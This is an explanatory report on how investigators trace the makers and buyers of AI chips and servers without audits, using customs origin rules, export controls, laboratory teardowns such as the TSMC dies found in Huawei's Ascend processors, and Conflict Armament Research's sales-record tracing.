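# Tracing the origin of AI hardware when manufacturers refuse audits

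## How AI hardware is made and sold, and what its origin means

AI hardware consists of the specialised processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, the fast memory beside them, and the servers that house both, usually by the thousand in data centres. Different companies, often in different countries, design the processors, manufacture them, supply the memory, join the parts, and build and sell the servers. Customs officers, export authorities, buyers and journalists still need to find out who made a particular part or where a particular machine went. The most direct way is an audit, an inspection of a company's site and records with its consent or under a legal right.

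Many manufacturers refuse audits, and many more are so far removed from the investigator that nobody has the standing to request one. Investigators must then rely on evidence from outside the factory, such as the hardware itself, invoices, customs entries and suppliers' statements. What this evidence can prove depends on how a server is made and what people mean by its origin.

### From design file to data centre

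Some AI servers run on the H200, a processor that the American company Nvidia sells to data centres. Nvidia designs the chip but owns no chip factory. It sends the finished design as a computer file, commonly in a format called GDSII, to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry uses the file to make photomasks, the stencils for the circuit pattern. Both companies then have copies of the dated file, the order for masks and the purchase order for wafers.

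Front-end fabrication, the making of circuits on silicon wafers, comes next. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200 in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* (2026). U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of Origin of an Analog Integrated Circuit* (2024), a ruling on a far simpler product, describes step by step the main operations, which are common to most chips. The foundry grows a thin layer of silicon on a bare wafer and oxidises it, adds further films, projects the circuit pattern through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, etches away unwanted material, implants ions to change the silicon's electrical behaviour, polishes the surface and adds metal wiring. It repeats many of these steps for each layer and then tests every circuit on the wafer.

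Wafers move through the plant in numbered lots. *The country of origin and marking of integrated circuits*, an older U.S. Customs and Border Protection case, describes how the foundry X-Fab shipped wafers from Malaysia to the American designer Cobham in lots of 25. Each wafer held about 7,000 dies, the pieces of silicon that each carry one chip's circuits. AI processors are so large that a wafer holds only around sixty. Together, the lot number, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer identify a single die and trace it to one factory. Some designers store all three inside the chip. If they don't, the foundry and the designer may be the only ones who have them.

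SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory dies that sit right beside the processor. This makes HBM production a choke point, because anyone who can monitor these three companies can cover most of the trade. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that some experts also see HBM as a choke point for China's own AI chips. The memory has its own lot numbers and invoices, so a finished AI chip has at least two manufacturing histories, and knowing one is not enough to establish the other.

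Packaging joins the dies, the memory and their connections into a finished chip. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The country of origin of System-on-Chip integrated circuits* (2025) describes the stages for processors designed by the American company AMD. The packager cuts the wafer into dies, prepares a base with solder bumps, places and solders the dies, connects them to one another, attaches a lid that spreads heat, and tests the result. AMD sends this work to China, Malaysia or Taiwan, depending on where capacity is available, so two processors of the same model can be packaged in different countries.

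The United States hosts 12 percent of the world's front-end fabrication and under 2 percent of its assembly, testing and packaging, according to estimates in *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023), a survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. About 85 percent of the chips that US-based companies sell are packaged in Taiwan, China, South Korea or Malaysia. The packager's records link wafer lots to a packaging lot, and the packaging lot to the code on the lid.

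Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then mount the chips on boards, commonly eight processors to a server, and build the machines for brands such as Dell and Supermicro or directly for cloud companies. The boards and chassis get serial numbers at this stage, and the assembler records which board went into which machine. The HS code, which customs authorities use to classify goods, also changes. A loose chip falls under heading 8542 and a server under 8471, so a processor can leave one country as an integrated circuit and enter another as part of a computer.

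The assembler or brand sells the server to a distributor, which sells it to a data centre operator, sometimes with more resellers in between. Each sale leaves an invoice, and each border crossing leaves freight papers and a customs entry. The operator may also record the server in an asset register and register its warranty.

No company in this chain needs the whole history, so none keeps it. The industry describes a supplier's distance from the maker of the finished product in tiers. A tier-one supplier sells to that maker, a tier-two supplier sells to tier one, and so on. For a server brand that buys processors directly from Nvidia, Nvidia is tier one and TSMC is tier two. The brand knows what it paid Nvidia but has no commercial reason to know the wafer lot, and suppliers generally don't pass on the foundry's name with the product.

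### Upstream and downstream

Investigators ask two questions about this chain. The upstream question is who made a part, which they answer by tracing it back towards the foundry. This matters for tariffs and procurement. From December 2027, for example, US law will bar federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from certain Chinese firms. The downstream question is where a machine went, which they answer by tracing it from the maker's first sale towards the final user. This matters mostly for export control, where the worry is diversion, the movement of goods to a user or country other than the one declared or permitted.

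Who made a piece of hardware and who has owned it since are separate questions that draw on different records. A wafer lot and die position can prove who fabricated a chip, but not who owns it today. An invoice with a serial number can place a server with a distributor in Singapore on a given day without showing who made the memory inside. Some cases need both kinds of record. An investigator who finds a server where it should not be will first work out who made it, then ask the maker who first bought it, and trace later sales from there.

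Even the question of where a chip went can have two correct answers. Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, so under BIS rules the chips had already arrived in China, even though mainland authorities had not yet let them in.

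### What "origin" can mean

Origin is even more ambiguous upstream, where it can mean the place of fabrication, the place of packaging, or the nationality of whoever owns the factory or the design. Laws use different definitions, and one product can have two origins within a single legal system. KPMG (2020) described an electric motor that a Mexican plant assembles from Chinese components. The motor could count as Mexican under the marking rules of the North American trade agreement then in force, and as Chinese when customs decided whether US tariffs on Chinese goods applied.

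For those tariffs, US customs officers use a test called substantial transformation. They ask whether a process turns an article into something with a "new name, character, or use". If it does, the country where that happened is the origin, and later work elsewhere changes the origin only if it passes the same test. Officers weigh all the evidence case by case. Courts have been reluctant to find a new character where the later work is only assembly, or a new use where the article's purpose was fixed beforehand.

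US customs has used the same test of origin, substantial transformation, for decades, but its conclusion for chips has reversed. In a decision of February 1980, it held that assembling silicon dies into finished integrated circuits was a substantial transformation, because the dies had no functional use until someone attached leads and sealed them. A later ruling by U.S. Customs and Border Protection followed that decision and named the Asian country of assembly as the origin. In the 2024 ruling, the agency reached the opposite result for 3PEAK, a company that designs analog chips in China, has foundries in Japan or Taiwan fabricate them, and packages them in China. The agency found that each die was already fully functional when it left the foundry, and called sawing and trimming minor processing. It therefore treated the chips as Japanese or Taiwanese, although they were designed and packaged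 in China. The agency presented this as an application of its old principle that origin depends on the step that makes the chip function, which in modern production is fabrication.

The AMD ruling extended the principle to processors that contain several dies. Although those dies are connected during packaging, U.S. Customs and Border Protection held that the finished processor comes from the United States or Taiwan, depending on where fabrication took place. The ruling did not address a processor with one die from each country, or one packaged with HBM. HBM makes the ruling's reasoning harder to apply to an AI chip, because the processor die cannot do the job that customers pay for until a packager joins it to its memory. The AMD case suggests that customs would still look to the processor die, but this is an inference, since the agency limits each ruling to its own facts. A complete server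 would need a separate determination.

Such rulings also have another weakness as evidence. The agency issues them on the assumption, subject to later verification, that the company has described its production accurately and completely. A ruling therefore establishes which country would be the origin if that description were correct. Establishing where the wafers actually came from still requires the foundry's records.

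China has a similar rule. On 11 April 2025 the China Semiconductor Industry Association, a state-backed trade body, told its members to declare the location of the wafer factory as the origin of an imported integrated circuit, packaged or not. ijiwei's *中半协紧急通知!集成电路原产地认定新规* (2025) reprinted the notice with the regulations behind it. When several countries share in production, the origin is the last country to make a substantial change to the product. The basic test for such a change is a new tariff classification, which for chips means a new four-digit heading. Turning a blank wafer into a chip changes the heading, but packaging a bare die does not, so packaging cannot change the origin. The association also advised importers to have purchase-order documents ready for customs inspection, which means that the designer and its foundry again hold the proof.

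The notice appeared the same day China announced a 125 percent duty on American goods, and its definition of origin determined which chipmakers would pay. According to TrendForce's *China’s New Chip Origin Rules Could Benefit Qualcomm, AMD* (2025), AMD and Qualcomm stood to avoid the duty because TSMC makes their chips, while Intel and Texas Instruments, which have factories in the United States, did not. Chen (2025), in *Chip war*, reported that shares of Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, rose 14 percent that day.

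BIS's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, based on a survey of American companies, counts a chipmaker as "PRC-based" only if both its headquarters and its manufacturing are in China. In the report, "manufactured" refers only to front-end fabrication. Plants that TSMC, Samsung or Texas Instruments run in China are in a separate category. Products that contained or probably contained a chip from a PRC-based foundry made up 66 percent of the surveyed companies' sales, and the share rose to 84 percent when BIS included foreign-owned plants in China.

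Suppose an American company designs a chip, a Taiwanese foundry fabricates it in Taiwan, and a plant in Malaysia packages it. The table gives the chip's origin under each rule, both in this case and if the foundry had fabricated it at a factory it owns in China.

| Rule | Deciding fact | Fabricated in Taiwan | Fabricated in the foundry's plant in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| US customs, 1980 decision | Assembly into a working circuit | Malaysia | Malaysia |
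| US customs, recent rulings | The step that makes the chip function | Taiwan | China |
| Chinese association's notice, 2025 | Location of the wafer factory | Taiwan | China |
| BIS survey definition | Place of fabrication and the maker's headquarters | Taiwan, not a Chinese maker | Fabricated in China, not by a PRC-based foundry |

The current rules all assign the chip in the original example to Taiwan, and they differ only when ownership and location are in different countries. None of them treats the chip as American, even though its design and brand are. Design does count in export control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes rules under which foundries and packagers must presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre processors unless the designer has approved or authorised status. The ways to rebut that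 presumption depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is. An advanced chip designed by a Chinese company and made by a Taiwanese foundry would thus be Taiwanese for customs purposes, but the foundry would have to treat it as a Chinese company's chip under export controls.

### Which AI chips the United States restricts

As of December 2026 the United States controls AI chips above set levels of computing power and density, along with the servers that contain them. Exporters need a licence to send them to any user in about 45 countries, including China, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on 19 November 2026 because of the risk of diversion, but exempted US-headquartered recipients on condition of reporting. Exporters also need a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent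 is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and Crowell & Moring (2026) noted that BIS confirmed in May that this covers overseas subsidiaries. BIS presumes refusal for China, with one exception, set out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It reviews exports from the United States of chips up to about the level of the H200 case by case, on conditions that include independent testing and a cap at half the volume shipped to American customers. Nvidia said on 17 November that it no longer ships its licensed chips to China, and Washington never allowed it to sell the newer Blackwell generation there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026). The November rule also covers rented computing. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies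 from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips by the conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For the United Arab Emirates, BIS presumes approval for most transfers and requires no licence for certain listed companies.

### What an audit would supply

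An auditor inside a chip company or a server assembler could settle most of these questions with four kinds of evidence. Purchase ledgers list the supplier of each batch of dies, memory or boards. Production records link those batches to finished goods, so the auditor can trace a serial number back through a packaging lot to a wafer lot. Stock counts show whether goods recorded as being in the warehouse are there. Interviews with buyers, line managers and warehouse staff explain gaps and sometimes contradict the paperwork. Much of the value comes from comparing the four, because a false invoice takes far more work to produce if it must also match the production records, the stock count and what staff remember. Even so, an audit covers one company at one time, and an auditor who finds a supplier's name in a ledger has to start again at that supplier.

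Refusal takes three forms. The company may decline, often by saying that component details are proprietary, and one respondent told BIS that its suppliers sometimes do this. Its government may block the visit or stop the company from answering. China has rules on supply chain inquiries, for example, and the Congressional Research Service reports that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users there. Or the investigator may have no right to demand an audit, as is usually the case for a journalist, a foreign customs service, or a buyer three tiers away from the factory with no contract there.

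## Identifying a chip's maker by examining the chip

A foundry's process leaves measurable traces in the silicon, and anyone who can buy a chip can look for them without the manufacturer's consent. Laboratories do this in a teardown, taking a product apart to identify its components and their makers. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights found a TSMC die inside an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei, which TSMC had stopped supplying in 2020 because of US export rules. Finding out how the die got there required other evidence.

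### The steps of a teardown

The laboratory first has to obtain samples, usually from resellers or used equipment. Phones are easy to buy, but data-centre processors that go mostly to large Chinese customers are not. TechInsights (2025) announced only in August 2025 that it had received Huawei's Ascend 910C, the successor to the 910B it had examined the year before. A careful laboratory records the seller, serial number and condition of each sample, because a repaired or altered unit is poor evidence of what left the factory.

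The packager prints or engraves a brand, a part number, a lot code and usually a date code on the package. The date code is often four digits for the year and week of packaging. These marks give the chip's claimed identity and age, but they are the easiest part of a chip to forge. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (Talukder, Ferdaus and Rahman, 2021) describes sellers who mark inferior chips as superior ones, and others who strip the casing from a used die and repackage it to look new. Even a genuine date code doesn't show when the die was made, because the die may have been stored for years before packaging.

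An X-ray then shows how many dies and memory stacks the package holds and how they connect. The sample is still intact at this point. To go further, a technician removes the lid and either dissolves the casing with hot acid or heats the package until the solder melts, after which the chip no longer works.

Designers often write a name, a year and a design code into one of the metal layers, where they can be read once the die is exposed. These marks are harder to fake than a package label because they are part of the photomask and are hard to change after fabrication. They can show who designed the die, and the year gives a rough earliest date. But the designer chooses the text, so a designer acting for someone else can leave out the real owner's name.

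A laboratory can compare the designs of chips by imaging their circuits. It strips each die layer by layer and photographs every layer, using an optical microscope for the overall layout and an electron microscope for the detail. At the resolution needed to see the smallest features, a stitched image may cover only about 64 by 50 micrometres, so one layer of a 600-square-millimetre die would need nearly 190,000 images. Analysts therefore photograph the whole die at low resolution and select small areas to study closely. If two dies have the same arrangement of cores, memory blocks and connections, they almost certainly come from the same design file, even if they carry different names.

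A chip's layout is weaker evidence of its factory than of its design. Photographs of the 910B's main die showed fewer processing cores than the die TSMC had made for the original Ascend 910, and press coverage attributed the new die to SMIC, China's largest foundry. The photographs established that Huawei had changed the design, but TechInsights later found that TSMC had made the die in the 910B it examined.

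A cross-section gives the strongest evidence of which foundry made a chip. The laboratory cuts through the die and images the cut edge with scanning and transmission electron microscopes. Analysts measure the spacing of the transistors and of the narrowest wires, note the materials, and compare the results with chips of known origin. TechInsights used this method to match a display processor from an Oppo phone to TSMC's 22-nanometre ultra-low-leakage process. Its *Samsung Exynos Octa 9820 Application Processor Samsung 8LPP ACMOS Essentials* lists cross-sections of both the logic and the on-chip memory in its contents, along with X-rays and die photographs.

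A match has to rest on several measurements, because any one of them can mislead. Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip is made with SMIC's newest process, N+3. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that the chip's narrowest wire spacing is 32.5 nanometres, compared with 36 nanometres in processors made with Intel's most advanced process, 18A. But N+3 packs in 38 percent fewer transistors per unit of area, according to *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* (James, 2026), and its density is close to that of TSMC's older N6 process. An analyst who looked only at wire spacing would wrongly rank SMIC ahead of Intel. The Kirin study was the first from a new laboratory at the research firm SemiAnalysis, and that laboratory could now check TechInsights' attributions.

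Even a good match identifies a process and the company that runs it, but not necessarily the plant. For instance, TSMC makes 16-nanometre chips in both Taiwan and China, and under current customs rules the plant's location decides a chip's origin.

Identifying the memory is usually easier because only three large manufacturers make HBM. The laboratory separates the HBM stack, reads the marks on its dies and compares their layout with known parts. The layout also shows the memory's generation.

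### The TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend processors

In 2020 the United States extended its export controls to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September of that year. When TechInsights found the TSMC die in the Ascend 910B, it raised the suspicion that one of the two companies had broken the rules. The Korea Times (2024) reported that TSMC repeated its denial, that Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect, and that TSMC had notified the US and Taiwanese authorities about a customer. At that stage nobody outside the companies knew how long the customer had been ordering from TSMC, whether it had any relationship with Huawei, or whether the dies TechInsights found had come through it.

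The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer allied with Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining equipment. According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025), the die that TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B, and TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after TechInsights' finding. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei. Industry sources cited in TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) described the alleged route, in which a third party orders the chips and has them shipped to China, where they are separated and packaged into AI processors. The House Select Committee on China (2026) called Sophgo a front company for Huawei, which remains an allegation. Using a figure from SemiAnalysis, the committee wrote that Sophgo had ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers as if they were for its own products.

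The teardown could establish that TSMC had made the die, but nothing in the silicon identified Sophgo. That link came from TSMC's knowledge of its customers and their designs, after the teardown showed which die to look for in its records. Even TSMC could see only one step down the supply chain. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) quotes the company's annual report as saying that its place in the chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the finished products.

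Estimates differ on how many dies Huawei obtained. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the number at over 2 million, citing industry sources. That would be enough for 1 million Ascend 910C processors, which use two dies each, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). Crypto News Navigator gave a figure of 2.9 million. If the dies cost $500 million in total, each cost about $250 on the lower estimate and about $170 on the higher. Both prices are plausible, so TSMC's invoices and wafer counts would be better evidence of the number than the total cost.

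In October 2025, TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix in multiple samples of the Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory was HBM2E, an older generation. A longer copy of the Bloomberg article, posted on a forum as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, adds that the Samsung and SK Hynix parts were in two different samples.

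According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that this was the die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recently manufactured one, and that production and sales of it had since stopped. Samsung and SK Hynix said they had stopped doing business with Huawei after the export restrictions.

All of these replies are compatible with the teardown, because Huawei could have built a 2025 processor from parts it bought earlier. Notebookcheck gave an expected output of 653,000 Ascend 910C processors at the current pace, which would need about 1.3 million dies, fewer than even the lower estimate of what Huawei had obtained. The think tank's sources said Huawei also held enough HBM for a year's production, and the think tank suggested that Huawei had bought much of it from Samsung, possibly through shell companies, before US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. A memory stack looks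 the same whether Samsung sold it to a permitted customer in 2023 or a smuggler delivered it in 2025. To tell these apart, investigators need a lot number that the manufacturer is willing to look up, or a sales record from somewhere else.

The 910C results are also weak evidence about Huawei's newer processors. The Russian-language article *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) reports that the Ascend 950 series already uses HBM of Huawei's own design, with 128 gigabytes in one version and 144 in the other. Huawei's name on the memory does not identify the factory that made it, so finding out would require a new teardown.

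### Whether the United States fined TSMC

The evidence points to a possible US penalty against TSMC over the Huawei dies and no actual fine, although some outlets, including Notebookcheck, have written that the company was fined $1 billion. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explained that the rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the unauthorised transactions, so $500 million in transactions would allow a $1 billion penalty. It added that the government had not yet taken official action. In similar cases, the Commerce Department first sends the company a proposed charging letter that lists the violations and calculates the fine, and the company has 30 days to respond.

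Later documents also contain no $1 billion fine against TSMC. In February 2026 BIS (2026) announced a settlement of about $252 million with the equipment maker Applied Materials and called it the second-highest penalty it had ever imposed. BIS had already imposed a $300 million penalty on the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023 over sales to Huawei, so a $1 billion penalty on TSMC would have made the Applied Materials penalty the third-highest. TSMC reported no material regulatory violations in its annual report for 2025, and listed monetary sanctions of zero for every year since 2021. As late as 6 August 2026, the House committee's chairman wrote that TSMC "now faces a potential $1 billion penalty".

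In January 2025, after the Huawei case, the government began requiring foundries to apply the presumption to advanced chips. Since November 2026, it has also required a licence when Chinese companies order advanced chips from foreign foundries, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

### How much a few samples can prove

Finding one TSMC die in one 910B proves that Huawei had at least one such die. Showing that every 910B contains TSMC dies, or that none contains a die from elsewhere, is much harder. The difference matters because Huawei has traditionally had either TSMC or SMIC make its AI chips.

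If a share *p* of all units contains another maker's die, the probability that none of *n* units picked independently at random contains one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, a value of *p* is ruled out if this probability is below 5 percent. The largest share that remains possible therefore satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If five sampled units all lack another maker's die, up to about 45 percent of all units could still contain one.

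| Random samples, all with the same maker's die | Share of units that could still contain another's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

The formula assumes random samples, which teardown samples rarely are. Five processors from one reseller may all come from the same packaging lot, in which case they provide little more evidence than one. Buying from several sellers and choosing units with different date codes helps more than buying extra units from the same seller.

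A laboratory that had opened only the first 910C sample would have correctly named one memory maker but would not have known that Huawei was also using another. Bloomberg wrote only that Huawei had used the foreign components in "at least some" of its processors.

### Tests that leave the chip intact

Opening 59 AI processors would be very expensive, so a test that identifies the maker without destroying the chip would be valuable. Researchers have tried to base such a test on the small electrical differences caused by a chip's factory and design.

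Talukder and colleagues tested this on static memory (SRAM), which is also built into processors. When SRAM powers up, each cell settles at 0 or 1 partly according to tiny imbalances between its transistors, and the overall pattern depends on the layout and the manufacturing process. The researchers recorded these patterns from 345 chips by five makers, trained a classifier on 230 of them and tested it on the other 115. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed chips and false matches, was 93 percent for identifying the maker and 71 percent for identifying the exact part number. It recognised every chip from Integrated Device Technology but only 80 percent of those from Cypress. The test was easier than a real investigation would be, because every chip came from one of the five makers in the training data.

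Talukder, Menon and colleagues (2019), in *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory*, had earlier studied DRAM, the kind of memory that HBM stacks are made of. They ran 25 ordinary memory modules from Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix faster than the manufacturers recommend, so that the memory made errors, and used the pattern of errors as a fingerprint. For each type of module, they trained a classifier on one module and measured the share of another module's memory pages that it accepted as the same type. For the four types with a usable comparison, the classifiers accepted on average between about 72 and 99 percent of the pages from modules of the same type, and never less than 57 percent from any one module. They accepted at most 29 percent of the pages from any module of a different type.

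In the test, the two modules of a fifth type did not match at all. Inspection showed that the second module's circuit board had a different layout from the one on its label, so the module was either mislabelled or counterfeit. The test did not distinguish between manufacturing plants, though. The classifier accepted Micron modules labelled as coming from Singapore and others labelled as coming from China as the same type. The researchers intended this, because they had defined types by maker and specification, but a customs officer would need to tell the two groups apart.

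Other work has tried to identify the factory directly. In one experiment, researchers had two factories make the same test circuits, 159 chips in all, and used software to tell the factories apart with up to 98.7 percent accuracy. The software distinguished two production lots from the same factory about as well. The chips used a decades-old 350-nanometre process, and the researchers had designed the circuits for this purpose. *A Machine Learning Approach to Fab-of-origin Attestation* (Ahmadi, Bidmeshki and colleagues, 2016) addresses the more practical problem of using electrical measurements to tell whether a chip came from an approved factory or is of unknown or undesired origin.

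None of these studies tested an AI processor or an HBM stack. Their results are compatible with BIS's finding that chips often carry no visible sign of who fabricated them. A company that checks the marks on a circuit board will often learn the brand but not the foundry, while a laboratory may be able to identify the foundry from features inside the chip. The cost of doing so is reasonable for a few expensive AI processors. The BIS survey dealt mainly with mature chips, and opening a sample of each would rarely be worth it because they are cheap and a single server contains many.

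Electrical tests would be cheaper, but they need reference chips of known origin. Talukder, Menon and colleagues noted that methods for identifying a foundry usually depend on test data from fabrication and packaging plants, which seldom publish it. They proposed that the manufacturer or a trusted third party train a classifier and release it. A manufacturer that refuses audits has little reason to do that, so investigators would have to build their own reference set from chips that teardowns have already traced to a foundry.

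## Following sales records from producer to buyer

In the Huawei case, TSMC's customer records linked the die to Sophgo. Producer-to-buyer tracing uses the same approach, starting with the maker's records and following each sale towards the final user. It requires an identifying mark on the item and a company willing to look it up.

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a UK-based organisation that investigates the diversion of weapons, has done this kind of tracing for more than a decade. Since 2022 it has used the method on thousands of chips from missiles and drones in Ukraine. In November 2026 Bloomberg reporters used much the same method on AI servers in Shanghai.

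### How CAR traces a chip

Spleeters (2024), CAR's deputy director of operations, described the method in *Testimony before the United States Senate*. Investigators document an item, ask its maker who bought it, combine the answers from different makers, and then study the trade of the buyers they have identified.

Field investigators take apart weapons recovered from the battlefield and photograph the components and their markings. A serial number identifies one item, while a lot or batch number covers everything from one production run. Small chips usually carry only a lot or date code, so the maker can at best list everyone who bought from that run.

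CAR then sends the maker a trace request, a letter asking who it sold an item with a given serial, lot or batch number to. The request includes all the markings, photographs and context that CAR has gathered, and the maker has 28 days to respond, according to WTTL's *Industry Cooperation in Arms Supply Tracing*. CAR and the maker also discuss what the maker is willing to share. CAR then summarises the answer in writing and gives the maker another 28 days to correct it or comment.

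Tracing parts through sales records is slow when the chain is long. If CAR had to question a maker and three intermediaries in turn, and each took all the time it was allowed to reply, the trace would take 32 weeks. According to Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026), Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's envoy for sanctions policy, said that parts reach Russia through three or four intermediaries and that one transistor went from the factory to a drone over Ukraine in seven months. A 32-week trace would take about as long as that diversion did.

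A manufacturer's reply can also show that a mark is false. *A Case For Tracing* reports that Conflict Armament Research (CAR) asked the Turkish gunmaker Girsan about two pistols that carried its name. Girsan confirmed that it had made one and identified the other as an unlicensed copy. Chipmakers give similar answers. According to the Russian-language outlet The Insider, Ukrainian intelligence found a transistor marked with the German company Infineon's name and a June 2025 date in a Russian drone, and Infineon said the part was most likely counterfeit. Infineon may be right, but a manufacturer that didn't want to explain a sale would also have reason to call the part counterfeit. A teardown of the transistor could test the claim.

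By February 2024, CAR had taken apart more than 220 Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapon systems in Ukraine and documented more than 10,000 semiconductors from over 250 producers and related entities. It had sent more than 1,000 trace requests and received more than 350 responses. From these it had confidentially identified over 200 companies of interest that were not under sanctions, half of them outside Russia. Citing these results, Spleeters said that Russia buys its chips through distributors in third countries and does not, as is popularly believed, strip them out of washing machines. He said investigators can identify those distributors.

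Investigators have since counted many more components. In May 2026 CAR reported on more than 800 missile and drone components seized in the Red Sea on their way to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Five percent came from Iran and the rest from 16 other countries and territories, according to The National's *Houthis expanding weapons cache with drones and missiles from Iran* (2026). By early August Ukraine's military intelligence agency had identified 5,816 foreign parts in 202 Russian weapon systems, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month* (2026). One was a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for running AI models inside machines, from the wreck of a cruise missile. By November Ukrainian prosecutors put the number of foreign components at more than 16,000. These totals count documented parts, and tracing lags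 far behind. The prosecutors told the Kyiv Independent that they had sent 28 requests for legal assistance to other countries.

Date codes reduce the number of sales records a manufacturer has to search. A Geran-4 attack drone that fell near Kyiv in mid-August 2026 contained nearly 100 foreign components, 12 of which had readable dates, seven of them from 2026. A diode attributed to the American company Vishay had the code 2607, for the seventh week of 2026. The code does not identify a buyer, but every sale of that diode between the factory and the drone plant must have happened in the six months before the drone fell, so Vishay would have to search only those months' invoices.

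### What partial answers can show

Tracing can work without most makers' help, because a company that supplies a weapons factory usually buys from many makers. CAR had received responses to only about 35 percent of its requests. Suppose one trading company supplied parts from ten makers, and each maker independently has a 35 percent chance of naming its buyers. The probability that at least three name the company is then 74 percent. The true figure would be lower, because a maker can respond without naming anyone or may know only the distributor that sold to the trading company.

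A distributor's name on several makers' lists is informative because this rarely happens by chance. Suppose 5,000 distributors could have handled the parts, and three makers each name 50 of them at random. Any given distributor has a 50 in 5,000 chance, or 0.01, of being on a particular maker's list, and a one in a million chance of being on all three. The expected number of distributors on all three lists is therefore 5,000 × 0.01³, or 0.005, so an investigator who finds even one has good reason to look closer. A match between only two lists would be much weaker evidence, because the expected overlap would be 5,000 × 0.01², or 0.5, and about two comparisons in five would produce at least one shared name by chance.

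However, makers do not sell at random. The largest distributors carry almost every maker's products, so they appear on almost every list whether or not they have done anything wrong. Suppose 20 of the 5,000 companies are so large that each maker has a 50% chance of naming each one. The expected number of these on all three lists is 20 × 0.5³, or 2.5, which is 500 times the earlier figure. Ranking companies by how many lists they appear on would therefore put the largest distributors at the top.

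The investigator has to know how often each distributor would appear in traces even without diversion. A distributor that handles 30 percent of a maker's sales should turn up in about 30 percent of that maker's traces, and only a higher share is a sign of diversion. A small trading company on three makers' lists is more suspicious, though it may specialise in the type of part that all three produce. CAR's last step, trade mapping, helps to separate these cases by examining the trade of the customers that makers have named, to check whether they still acquire semiconductors through companies in third countries.

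### Why makers do not answer

Some makers' contracts have confidentiality clauses that forbid them to disclose who bought what. Spleeters urged companies to consider whether evidence of diversion is reason enough to waive those clauses. Other makers have not kept the sales records. Many makers also lack point-of-sale data, the distributors' records of their own sales. Without it, a maker knows which distributor bought a batch but not who bought from the distributor. Spleeters told the senators that chip companies know little about sales beyond one or two layers of distribution.

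A manufacturer is refusing to help with a trace only when it withholds sales records as confidential. If it never collected its distributors' sales data, the trace would stop at the distributor even if the company gave an auditor all its records. Spleeters therefore recommended that manufacturers require this data from their distributors.

In September 2024 four American chipmakers testified about trace requests before a Senate subcommittee. AMD's chief compliance officer, Tiffany Scurry, said the company had received "dozens and dozens" of requests and had answered all except those for chips whose markings had been covered or scratched out, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Chipmakers Say They're Improving Their Ability to Review Products*. AMD uses photographs to research manufacturing dates and shipments, and was trying to arrange to examine the parts in person. Shannon Thompson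 of Texas Instruments said the company had been in talks with CAR since February but had to work through confidentiality issues, because tracing involves customer information and the parts change hands many times. Analog Devices and Intel also said they were working with non-profit organisations on tracing.

All four witnesses said they knew of no Russian weapons containing chips made after the February 2022 invasion. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, found it hard to believe that Russia was relying on old chips. Conflict Armament Research had reported that in March 2023 it found components made after the invasion, and that a month later it found a drone containing a voltage converter made in January 2023. It did not attribute these parts to the four companies. The dated parts in the Geran-4 show that chips now reach Russia within months of production.

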